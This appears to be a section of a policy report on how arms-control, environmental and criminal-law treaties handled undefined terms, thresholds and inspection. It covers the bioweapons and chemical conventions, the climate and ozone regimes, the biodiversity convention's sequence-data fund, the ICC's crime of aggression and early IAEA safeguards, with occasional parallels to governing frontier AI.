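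The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards began secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, which at its height employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme ran through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation, but no one had the right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council investigation. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty.

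Anthrax in a bomb is a biological weapon on any reading of the words, so no one needed a better definition to recognise the offence. The other members lacked inspectors and regular declarations for them to check.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add definitions and an institution to their treaty. From 1995 they negotiated a verification protocol that would have created an organisation with powers to visit sites and investigate. They disagreed partly over definitions. Russia wanted lists and threshold quantities, while other governments feared that these would narrow the general ban. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch countries that cheated and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. The talks collapsed, and no later attempt has got as far.

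In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created an Implementation Support Unit inside the UN's disarmament office. It began with three staff and now has four posts, while the OPCW employs around 500 people. The unit helps governments exchange information and cannot investigate anyone. In 2022 a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification. In December 2024 the group nearly reached consensus on a package that would have created mechanisms for scientific review and technical cooperation. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectors. The group's mandate runs until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

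### How much the comparison can bear

The inspectorate may seem to explain the difference between the chemical and biological conventions. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, and the biological convention has no comparable record. States also found it much harder to add an institution to a signed treaty than to include one at the start.

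But the treaties differed in other ways. States finished the biological convention during the Cold War and the chemical one just after it, when Moscow had already accepted inspections. Inspectors can weigh chemical arsenals in their depots, whereas a few vials of bacteria can be grown into a large stock within weeks, in equipment that also makes vaccines. The chemical industry worked with the negotiators and tested inspections in its own plants, while American drug and biotechnology companies were much warier of the biological protocol. An inspectorate designed for tonnes of nerve agent might have found little in the Soviet biological laboratories, even with full access.

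Inspectors have also missed things. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. In September 2017, less than six months before the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes.

Toxins provide the closest thing to a fair comparison because both treaties cover them. Soviet-bloc delegates argued for years that the biological convention already dealt with toxins, so listing them again was pointless. The Soviet Union dropped this position in late 1989, and ricin, which comes from castor beans, was listed in Schedule 1 along with saxitoxin. A government with a facility that makes more than 100 grams of ricin a year must now declare it to the OPCW and admit inspectors. Under the biological convention, the same government is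 only expected to join a yearly information exchange, which is not legally binding. Only about half of the members submit anything.

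## How did the climate and ozone treaties begin without fixed targets?

The chemical weapons negotiators finished their definition and their inspectorate within weeks of each other, but governments dealt with the ozone layer, and later the climate, in stages. Each time, they began with a framework convention that set an aim and set up institutions but required no cuts. They agreed the first binding cuts on ozone two and a half years later, and have since ended almost all use of the chemicals concerned. The first binding cuts on climate took five and a half years, and global emissions are now about 50% higher than in 1990. Both treaties put institutions first, so that choice can't by itself explain the difference in results.

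### An aim without a number

Article 2 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992) sets the aim of stabilising the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference" with the climate, but it doesn't specify that level. The parties should reach the level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt, without threatening food production or economic development.

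The drafters defined the treaty's scope more carefully. Article 1 defines a greenhouse gas as any gas in the atmosphere, natural or man-made, that absorbs and re-emits infrared radiation, so it covers gases that nobody had yet made in 1992. They left out a threshold for "dangerous" interference with the climate because they could not have agreed on one. A rise in sea level that would ruin Tuvalu might do Russia very little harm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the scientific body that governments set up in 1988, has treated "dangerous" as a political judgement that science can inform but not make.

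The closest the 1992 climate convention came to a target was a passage in which rich countries aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The United States had refused a binding target, but the wording was loose enough for it to sign.

The convention took effect in March 1994. It created a yearly conference of the parties, a secretariat, a funding mechanism and two standing committees, one for scientific advice and one for implementation. It also required the conference to review at its first session whether the rich countries' commitments were adequate. At that session, in Berlin in 1995, the parties decided that the commitments were inadequate and opened the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol.

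### The numbers arrive

At Kyoto in December 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels, on average, over 2008–2012. The European Union (EU) accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Australia was allowed an 8% increase. Negotiators reached these figures by bargaining rather than deriving them from Article 2 of the climate convention, because countries had not agreed what concentration of greenhouse gases the cuts should lead to.

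The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada withdrew from it. In 2012 the remaining parties agreed to a second round of targets for 2013–2020, in an amendment that each of them had to ratify. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

A global number first appeared at Copenhagen in 2009, where a group of leaders wrote an accord recognising "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Several states, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected, so the conference only "took note" of the accord. A year later in Cancún, the parties adopted the 2°C goal in a formal decision and agreed to review whether it should be 1.5°C. The measure had changed from concentrations, the only quantity Article 2 mentions, to each country's emissions in Kyoto and then to temperature in Copenhagen. The parties have never adopted a figure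 for concentrations.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 wrote a temperature goal into a treaty. Its parties aim to hold warming to "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, the limit small island states had demanded. Each government decides its own contribution, so the treaty has no formula for dividing up the work.

That left two temperatures, and governments disagreed over how much weight the lower one carried. In an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, unanimously treated 1.5°C as the primary agreed goal and noted that even this much warming isn't considered safe, according to *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation. The judges relied partly on later decisions by the parties, such as the one at Glasgow in 2021, which they read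 as agreements about what the Paris text means. In effect, the parties had supplied the missing definition by repeating the lower number in those decisions, and the court accepted it.

Advisory opinions do not bind states, although this one could encourage lawsuits. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ* (2025), the court concluded that those harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations. But the 1.5°C target came late. Fifteen months after the opinion, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that a lasting breach of 1.5°C was "imminent and unavoidable", in a report excerpted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). In UNEP's most optimistic scenario, warming now peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and falls back by 2100.

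### What stayed as it was in 1992

The convention has two lists of countries. Annex I names those that should lead in cutting emissions, broadly the rich countries of 1992 and the former Soviet bloc. Annex II names those that should also pay. The parties were to review both lists by the end of 1998, but could move a country only with its approval. A few countries have since joined Annex I, mostly small European ones, and Turkey was removed from Annex II at its own request. China, Singapore and Qatar have never been on either list, though China has been the largest emitter for about two decades.

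The lists of countries annexed to the 1992 climate convention were reasonable at the time, but they later helped keep the United States, the largest emitter in 1997, out of the Kyoto Protocol. Negotiators had agreed in Berlin that developing countries would take on no new commitments. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that set targets for rich countries without new commitments for developing ones in the same period. The Paris Agreement avoids the annexes and refers to "developed" and "developing" countries without saying which are which.

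The parties to the climate convention have never adopted a voting rule. The convention requires the conference to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, and the draft rules contained alternative versions of Rule 42, on voting. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters would not accept majority votes on matters of substance, which prevented consensus. Every year the conference applies the draft rules except the one on voting.

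The parties also haven't settled what consensus means. In Cancún the chair overruled Bolivia, saying that one country could not have a veto. Two years later in Doha, another chair gavelled through a decision while Russia was trying to object. Russia retaliated in 2013 by holding up one of the standing committees for a whole session, and got decision-making onto the conference's agenda, where it remains. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the parties failed to agree on the item in November 2026 and carried it over to the next session under another of the draft rules.

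The same session, in Antalya, Turkey, also failed to adopt its main political text. The EU insisted on explicitly mentioning a move away from fossil fuels, which many developing countries would not accept. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries, blame the EU. European delegates would presumably blame the developing countries, but who was at fault would matter less under a voting rule.

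### Ozone: from a promise to a list

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was even weaker. Its parties promised "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer and agreed to share research. An annex listed chemicals that might affect ozone, but only as subjects for study.

Governments had tried to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and failed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in aerosol sprays, which several of them had already done at home. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which suited companies with unused capacity. The two sides signed the convention without limits and agreed to keep negotiating. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

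The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Its first annex listed five CFCs, used in refrigerators, foams and sprays, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries would freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten more years.

To compare chemicals, the parties multiply each tonne by a score for how much ozone it destroys relative to CFC-11. One halon has a score of 10, so a tonne of it counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. The parties calculate a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which they can check from factory and customs records. Training compute predicts an AI model's capabilities much less reliably than these scores predict ozone loss.

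The halving was also the default under the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, and would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A government that wanted a weaker treaty had to assemble that majority, whereas in the climate talks nothing happens by default.

### The adjustment rule

An adjustment is a change to a treaty's limits that binds members without fresh ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol it works like this:

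1. At least every four years the parties review the limits with the help of expert panels. There are now three, covering the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and costs. The last includes engineers from industry, who tend to know whether a substitute works.
2. A party proposes a change, and the secretariat sends it to all the others at least six months before the meeting.
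3. The parties try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change. In 1987 this majority also had to represent half of the members' total consumption, so the United States and the European Community together could block it. The text of the 1990 London Amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's permanent staff, replaced that condition with a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
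4. The treaty's depositary notifies everyone, and the change normally takes effect six months later. The clause, quoted in a note to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes it binding on all parties. A government that can't live with the change can only leave the protocol, which takes a year's notice.

The parties have so far adopted their adjustments by consensus. The option of a vote may still have an effect, because a delegation that expects to lose has a reason to settle.

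Adjustments can change the amounts, the dates and the ozone-depletion scores, but only for chemicals already on the lists. To add a chemical, the parties need an amendment, which each state must ratify.

### How a half cut became a ban

The parties tightened the CFC limits twice in five years. The table shows how much a developed country could still consume, as a share of its 1986 consumption.

| Schedule | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 |
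|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| London, 1990 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% | 0 | 0 |

Under the original Montreal schedule, a country that used 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 would have been allowed about 40,500 tonnes in total from 1995 to 2000. The London revision cut that total to 14,500 tonnes, and the Copenhagen revision cut it to 2,500, all of it in 1995. By ratifying the original protocol, the country's legislature had agreed both to a half cut and to the procedure that turned it into a ban on nearly all uses.

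The panels' findings led to both steps. By 1991 scientists had found ozone loss over the populated northern middle latitudes, in spring and summer as well as winter, and the technology panel reported that industry could replace CFCs sooner than the London dates required. The parties agreed on the London changes, set out in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), on 29 June 1990, and the changes took effect on 7 March 1991. The Copenhagen changes took effect ten months after they were agreed.

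Refrigerator makers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol was for substances that deplete the ozone layer, so it was unclear whether it could cover HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary briefing, explains that the parties justified adding HFCs by pointing to the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose duties extend to changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. The convention's loose wording thus helped the parties widen the protocol.

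Negotiations on the Kigali Amendment took seven years and ended with an all-night session in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Developed countries are to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% or 85% by the mid-2040s. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

### Emissions and ozone since

Global greenhouse gas emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. UNEP calculated that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require a 45% cut by 2035, but the new national plans, which about two-thirds of countries have submitted, would cut emissions by 11–15%. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. The climate treaties may still have done some good, since UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

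The parties to the ozone treaties have phased out 99.5% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026. According to NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, the latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A single year's ozone hole is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in recent decades, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusual winds. But a scientist quoted by NOAA (2026) estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

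The ozone treaty has its own problem with definitions. Since the London Amendment, "production" has excluded chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments assumed only 0.5% of this feedstock would escape and that production would fall. They project that 3.6% will escape, which could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, a summary from the International Institute of Refrigeration. IISD reported that the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025. The parties can adjust a limit in months, but this exemption is in the treaty's definitions, which the adjustment rule doesn't cover.

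### Why ozone went better

The two Copenhagen texts of 1992 show roughly how much time the adjustment rule saved. The adjustment on CFCs bound every party by September 1993. The amendment adopted at the same meeting, which added several new chemicals, took effect in June 1994 and only for states that had ratified it. China and India, two of the most important parties, did not ratify it until 2003. The adjustment therefore took effect nine months sooner than the amendment for the first states to ratify, and about ten years sooner for China and India. The ten years matter less than they seem to, because developing countries had later deadlines anyway.

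States also have to be willing to accept such a rule. Oil exporters would hardly have joined a climate treaty under which two-thirds of the members could order a faster end to oil. They have spent three decades resisting a voting rule for much smaller decisions. Governments accepted the adjustment rule for CFCs partly because they didn't expect it to cost them much. This suggests that the rule contributed to the ozone treaty's success but was itself partly a result of the problem being easy.

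Ozone was an easier problem than climate partly because a few dozen companies made the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. Greenhouse gas emissions are also concentrated if we count by government, since the G20 countries produce about three-quarters of them, but they come from millions of farms, power stations and factories and more than a billion vehicles. Frontier AI looks more like CFCs in this respect, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

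CFCs were also fairly cheap to replace. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that, for Americans alone, the benefits of a 50% cut, mostly fewer skin cancer deaths, would far exceed the cost. The treaty itself helped lower the cost. DuPont had shelved its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when it saw no market for them, and restarted it once controls looked likely. AI is closer to oil in this respect, because a government that stops its companies from training a frontier model can't offer them a substitute.

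Cheap substitutes can't fully explain why the ozone treaty worked better than the climate treaties, because both covered HFCs, with different results. Kyoto included them from 1997, but in 2016 world consumption was still growing by 10–15% a year. After the ozone treaty's Kigali Amendment that year, consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat says limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' limits on emissions. Kyoto also set no targets for developing countries, where HFC use was growing fast, and rich countries could meet theirs by cutting other gases. But substitutes were better by 2016 than in 1997, so some of the fall might have happened without Kigali.

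The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals, and later some products containing them, from countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, probably in large part because of these rules. The climate treaties contain nothing similar. The EU introduced a carbon charge on imports on its own, and developing countries complained about it at Antalya.

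They are a less convincing explanation for China and India. Both governments had said they would not join without money for the switch. In London in 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay for it, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 the parties agreed a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years.

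## What happens when a treaty body starts work with a key term undefined?

At the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992, governments opened two treaties for signature. The climate convention set a goal without a figure. The Convention on Biological Diversity defined its main terms broadly enough that negotiators could expect the definitions to last, but biologists have since learned to do things that the definitions fit badly. The treaty's members continued their work anyway, and in one case set up a fund to collect money for the use of something they have never defined.

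The founders of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for the gravest international crimes, handled a missing definition differently. Their 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute, listed the crime of aggression, roughly the crime of starting an illegal war, but barred the court from trying anyone for it until the members agreed on a definition.

### What counts as a modified organism

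Article 2 of the biodiversity convention defines biotechnology as any technological application that uses living things, or derivatives of them, to make or modify products or processes. This covers both brewing beer and editing the genes of a wheat plant.

The convention also uses the term "living modified organisms" without defining it. Its members promised to consider a protocol on the subject and spent the late 1990s negotiating one. Talks broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, largely over bulk shipments of modified grain, but governments finished the text in Montreal in January 2000. Under the Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, an exporter needs the importing country's agreement before first shipping a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting.

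The protocol's definition is much narrower than the convention's definition of biotechnology. A living modified organism has a "novel combination of genetic material obtained through the use of modern biotechnology". Modern biotechnology means either laboratory techniques that work directly on DNA or RNA, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. The technique must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination and must not be one that traditional breeders use. Maize with an added bacterial gene that kills insects, the sort of crop negotiators had in mind, meets every part of the definition.

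### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is a loose name for efforts to design and build living systems much as engineers build machines. It reached the convention's agenda in October 2010, five months after Craig Venter's laboratory in the United States announced a bacterium that ran on a genome the scientists had assembled. The parties, meeting in Nagoya, Japan, asked governments to be cautious about releasing synthetic life and to send in information about it.

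The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had no definition of synthetic biology to work with until December 2016, when they acknowledged one from an expert group, but only as a useful starting point for discussion. It described synthetic biology as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology" that makes it easier and faster to understand, design and modify living things. No state has any duty that depends on this definition. It would be a poor basis for one, because nobody could use it to tell where ordinary genetic engineering stops and synthetic biology begins.

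The vagueness has done less harm than one might expect, because the Cartagena definition of living modified organisms already covers most cases. The expert group concluded in 2017 that most organisms made by synthetic biology up to then met that definition, including those with gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would allow. Campaigners asked for a moratorium on gene drives in 2016, but the parties declined. In 2024 the Cartagena parties welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives.

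Members still disagree on the wider subject of synthetic biology. In August 2026, Chauhan reported mixed consensus on it at the convention's scientific body (*Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi*). Two months later, the parties adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026).

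### A mushroom with a few letters missing

Gene editing is a harder case for the Cartagena wording. In CRISPR, which researchers turned into an editing tool in 2012, a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to cut the DNA at a chosen place in the genome. The cell often loses a few letters of its code when it repairs the cut, which can switch the gene off. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University did this to a mushroom so that it would brown more slowly. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture said it did not need to regulate the mushroom.

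The United States belongs to neither treaty, so nobody had to apply the Cartagena definition, which a member state would have found hard to apply. The mushroom meets part of it, since it is alive and the researchers used laboratory-made genetic material to change it. But the technique must also overcome a natural barrier, and it is unclear whether it did, because a wild mushroom could lose the same few letters of DNA by chance. It is also unclear whether the result is a "novel combination". An official who takes "combination" to mean adding something will say no, while one who compares whole genomes will say yes, because this exact sequence is new.

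Governments that have ratified the protocol have reached opposite answers. Japan decided in 2019 that an edited organism isn't a living modified organism if no foreign genetic material remains in it, and a company began selling an edited tomato there in 2021. South Africa decided in 2021 to regulate edited plants under its law on genetically modified organisms. The protocol's members have never collectively decided which reading is right, so countries that want to grow and export edited crops can adopt the lenient one without the other members' approval.

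### Genetic data, under a name nobody likes

The biodiversity convention also has a weak point in its benefit-sharing clauses. Under Article 15, countries control access to their genetic resources, and whoever uses those resources should share the benefits on agreed terms. The convention defines genetic resources as genetic *material* of actual or potential value.

Scientists can read an organism's genetic code and store it in a computer (John and Chandrashekar, 2026, *CBD COP17*). Suppose a scientist sequences a bacterium from a Kenyan lake and puts the result in a public database. A company in Boston downloads it, orders a synthetic copy of one gene, and sells the enzyme the gene produces. Read literally, Article 2 gives Kenya no claim, because the company has used only information and no physical material. Many developing countries argued that this made the benefit-sharing bargain worthless.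 Countries with large biotechnology industries replied that data aren't material, and many scientists worried about losing free access to the databases.

The parties took up the problem in 2016 under the name "digital sequence information on genetic resources". Experts soon complained about the term, but the parties kept it as a placeholder. In 2020 an expert group set out what the term might cover. The narrowest option was DNA and RNA sequences, a wider one added proteins, and the widest added metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use. The parties have adopted none of these options. Negotiators of the 2023 treaty on the high seas borrowed the term without defining it.

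In December 2022 the parties still had not defined the data, but they agreed that its users should share the benefits through a worldwide mechanism with a fund. Two years later in Cali, Colombia, they based the charge on a company's size and sector, so nobody has to define the data or trace which sequence went into which product. Firms above a certain size in listed sectors, such as drugs, cosmetics or plant breeding, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

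### $7,085

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. In a preparatory document, its designers had mentioned raising a billion dollars a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Three small companies gave the money: Prozomix $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged another $3,571 between them.

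Payment is voluntary. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. The 2024 decision invites governments to encourage payment through their own laws, but a policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had such a law or was discussing one. Companies also worry about paying twice, once to the fund and again to a government that doesn't recognise the fund's certificate.

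Some companies blame unfinished rules. At talks in Rome in early 2025, a business representative said that corporations were waiting for detail but would not say what kind, according to Devex's *Circus minimus*. The drug industry has been trying to shape that detail. In *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, Sherrington and Healy (2026) report from documents they obtained that the industry's international federation called for a "radical rethink" of the scheme's rationale. The federation told AFP that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on inaccurate assumptions about how researchers use data to discover medicines.

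The fund is probably empty mainly because payment is voluntary. Companies would have little reason to pay even if everyone agreed on what sequence information was. But the lack of a definition makes it harder to move to compulsory payment, because a parliament that wanted to charge for the use of sequence data would have to define both "sequence data" and "use".

### What the parties did in Yerevan

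The parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. In the last days, the conference president put a nearly pure version of the sequencing question to ministers in a letter, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*. The president asked whether the fund should start operating now and face a review at the next conference, or wait until its rules were more refined.

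The letter also asked whether companies should calculate their payment on everything they sell or only on products that use sequence data. A drug company with $40 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit would owe $100 million on the profit formula or $40 million on the revenue formula, and would presumably choose the second. If only a twentieth of its revenue came from products that used sequence data, a charge on those products alone would be $2 million. The company would then have a strong interest in how "use" is defined, because almost any modern drug programme consults a sequence database at some point, and a broad definition would apply the charge to nearly everything it sells.

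Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts on 31 October. The president's draft decision on sequence data, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, was a compromise between starting and waiting. It reaffirmed the two rates and allowed the fund's steering committee to issue certificates on a transitional basis. It also created a working group to develop the mechanism further and report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. The committee could pay out money before then only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

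The draft also invited governments and others to submit views on the term "direct and indirect use of digital sequence information". Ten years after the subject reached the agenda and four years after deciding to build the mechanism, the parties were still collecting opinions on what it charges for. The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, warned in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) against letting the mechanism become another route for digitising and selling poorer countries' genetic resources without fair benefit-sharing.

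### A crime that the court could not try

The idea of aggression was decades old by 1998. The Nuremberg judges had convicted German leaders of crimes against peace in 1946. In 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression by states to guide the Security Council, listing acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade.

At the Rome conference, governments disagreed about the definition of aggression and, more bitterly, about the Security Council's role. The Council's permanent members wanted the court to wait until the Council had found an act of aggression, which would have let any of the five veto a case against itself or an ally. Many developing countries rejected that condition but insisted on including the crime. As a compromise, Article 5 listed aggression alongside genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but gave the court no power over it until the court's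 member states had adopted a definition and set the conditions for using that power.

The statute took effect in 2002. A working group that was also open to non-members drafted a definition, and the members adopted it by consensus in Kampala in June 2010. It applies only to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action. They commit the crime if they plan, prepare, start or carry out an act of aggression that by its "character, gravity and scale" is a manifest violation of the UN Charter. Its list of acts of aggression comes from the 1974 resolution, so much of the wording was available before the Rome conference began. The harder argument in the twelve years between Rome and Kampala was over who could start a case.

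The permanent members lost on that point. If the Council has made no finding within six months, the court's prosecutor can go ahead with the judges' permission. But the court's member states delayed this power by requiring thirty ratifications, a year's wait after the thirtieth, and another decision no earlier than 2017. They took that decision in December 2017, and the court's power began on 17 July 2018, exactly twenty years after states adopted the statute.

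### What was left when the lock came off

France and Britain would not agree to activate the crime unless the court was barred from trying nationals of members that had not accepted the 2010 amendments. The other members gave way. The Kampala text already excluded the nationals of non-members, and it lets a member opt out by filing a declaration. The table shows what the court can do after an invasion if the Security Council has not referred the case.

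| Attacking state | State attacked | War crimes during the invasion | The crime of aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a member | Member that accepted the amendments | Yes | No |
| Member that did not accept them | Member that accepted them | Yes | No |
| Member that accepted them | Member that did not | Yes | No |
| Member that accepted them | Member that accepted them | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker opted out |

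The Council can refer any of these cases, but each permanent member can veto a referral.

The International Criminal Court's founding treaty lists four crimes in the same article, but the court's reach differs among them, mainly because states defined three in 1998 and the fourth, aggression, later. A state that joins the court must accept the first three. As with most treaty amendments, it can refuse the one defining aggression and remain a member, and by 2025 only about 50 of the 125 members had accepted it.

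Russia is not a member of the court. In February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had accepted the court's power over the other crimes. In March 2023 the judges issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children, but the court could not charge him with starting the war. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, signed an agreement to create a special tribunal for that crime.

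Two weeks later the ICC's members held a special session in New York to review the rules. Germany, Costa Rica, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed treating aggression like the other crimes, so that an attack on a member's territory would be enough to give the court jurisdiction. Members including France and Britain opposed the proposal, and the United States, a non-member, also spoke against it. The members put the question off to another special session in 2029, and the court has never tried anyone for aggression.

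### Acting early or waiting

The biodiversity body acted while its key term was still undefined. Its members learned that large companies will not pay voluntarily and that a certificate is worth little unless national governments recognize it. They could not have learned this by drafting. The ICC learned nothing comparable about aggression between 1998 and 2018, because it had no such cases.

The two systems also differ in legal force. Governments could accept payments for an undefined thing partly because the payments were voluntary. If the decision in Cali had been binding, delegations would almost certainly have fought over the definition first. The ICC's members waited for a definition because a conviction can mean thirty years in prison, and judges can't fairly imprison somebody for an undefined crime. Withholding a power until its key term is defined therefore makes more sense where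 the penalties are severe, although the power that the ICC's members eventually activated wasn't a strong one.

Companies that use sequence data, and the countries that host them, gained most from the undefined term because they kept free access and paid almost nothing. Researchers everywhere, including in countries that want the money, also kept their free databases. The countries and communities that the fund was supposed to pay lost out. The delay in defining aggression protected leaders who might order an invasion, and the governments with the strongest armies had the most to lose from an early definition. Smaller states did gain something by waiting, because they kept the Council from controlling every prosecution. If they had insisted on a definition in 1998, they might have got nothing, since the likely alternative was to leave aggression out.

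In both cases experts had workable wording long before governments would use it. The 2020 group had three usable definitions of sequence information, and the 1974 list of aggressive acts needed little change. Governments held back because a definition would have determined who had to pay or who could go on trial. The same could easily happen with "frontier model".

Neither treaty had a default like the Montreal Protocol's halving of CFCs, so a state could block action just by continuing to disagree. Some AI proposals, covered in a later section, would also lock or release limits at a later date. The drafters of such a clause could add a provisional definition that applies until the members agree on a better one, which would give the states with the most advanced developers a reason to negotiate quickly.

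## Where did the nuclear regime get its numbers?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material into weapons. It plans its inspections around the amount of material a country would need for a first bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. A group of advisers proposed that figure in 1977 as a provisional guideline. The agency still uses it, though no treaty contains it.

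### An agency before a treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953 to share nuclear technology while keeping it out of weapons. Its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957. Governments thought uranium was scarce and expected the agency to ration fuel and inspect whoever received it. But uranium turned out to be plentiful, and countries bought it directly from producers (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2019 textbook on the agency's inspections).

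The agency kept its inspection powers, which were broad on paper. Article XII of the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data and to any person". But joining the agency did not oblige a state to accept inspections. A state accepted them if it asked for them, or if the agency or another supplier made them a condition of help. The first inspections, in 1961, covered only the items listed in each agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

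The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in March 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept the agency's inspections, called safeguards, of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. A committee of the agency's members wrote the standard inspection agreement between April 1970 and March 1971. The committee could work quickly because the agency already had a complete draft.

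| Year | Step | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The agency's Statute | A body with power to inspect | Which states must accept inspection |
| 1961 | First inspections | Checks on listed items | Everything else in the country |
| 1970 | NPT | Who is a nuclear-weapon state; checks on all peaceful nuclear material | "Nuclear weapon", "manufacture", the inspection rules |
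| 1971 | Standard agreement | The inspection rules and their aim | How much material matters, and how soon inspectors must notice a loss |
| 1977 | Advisers' figures | Provisional numbers for both | Whether the numbers were right |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol | Wider access for inspectors | Whether each state would accept it |

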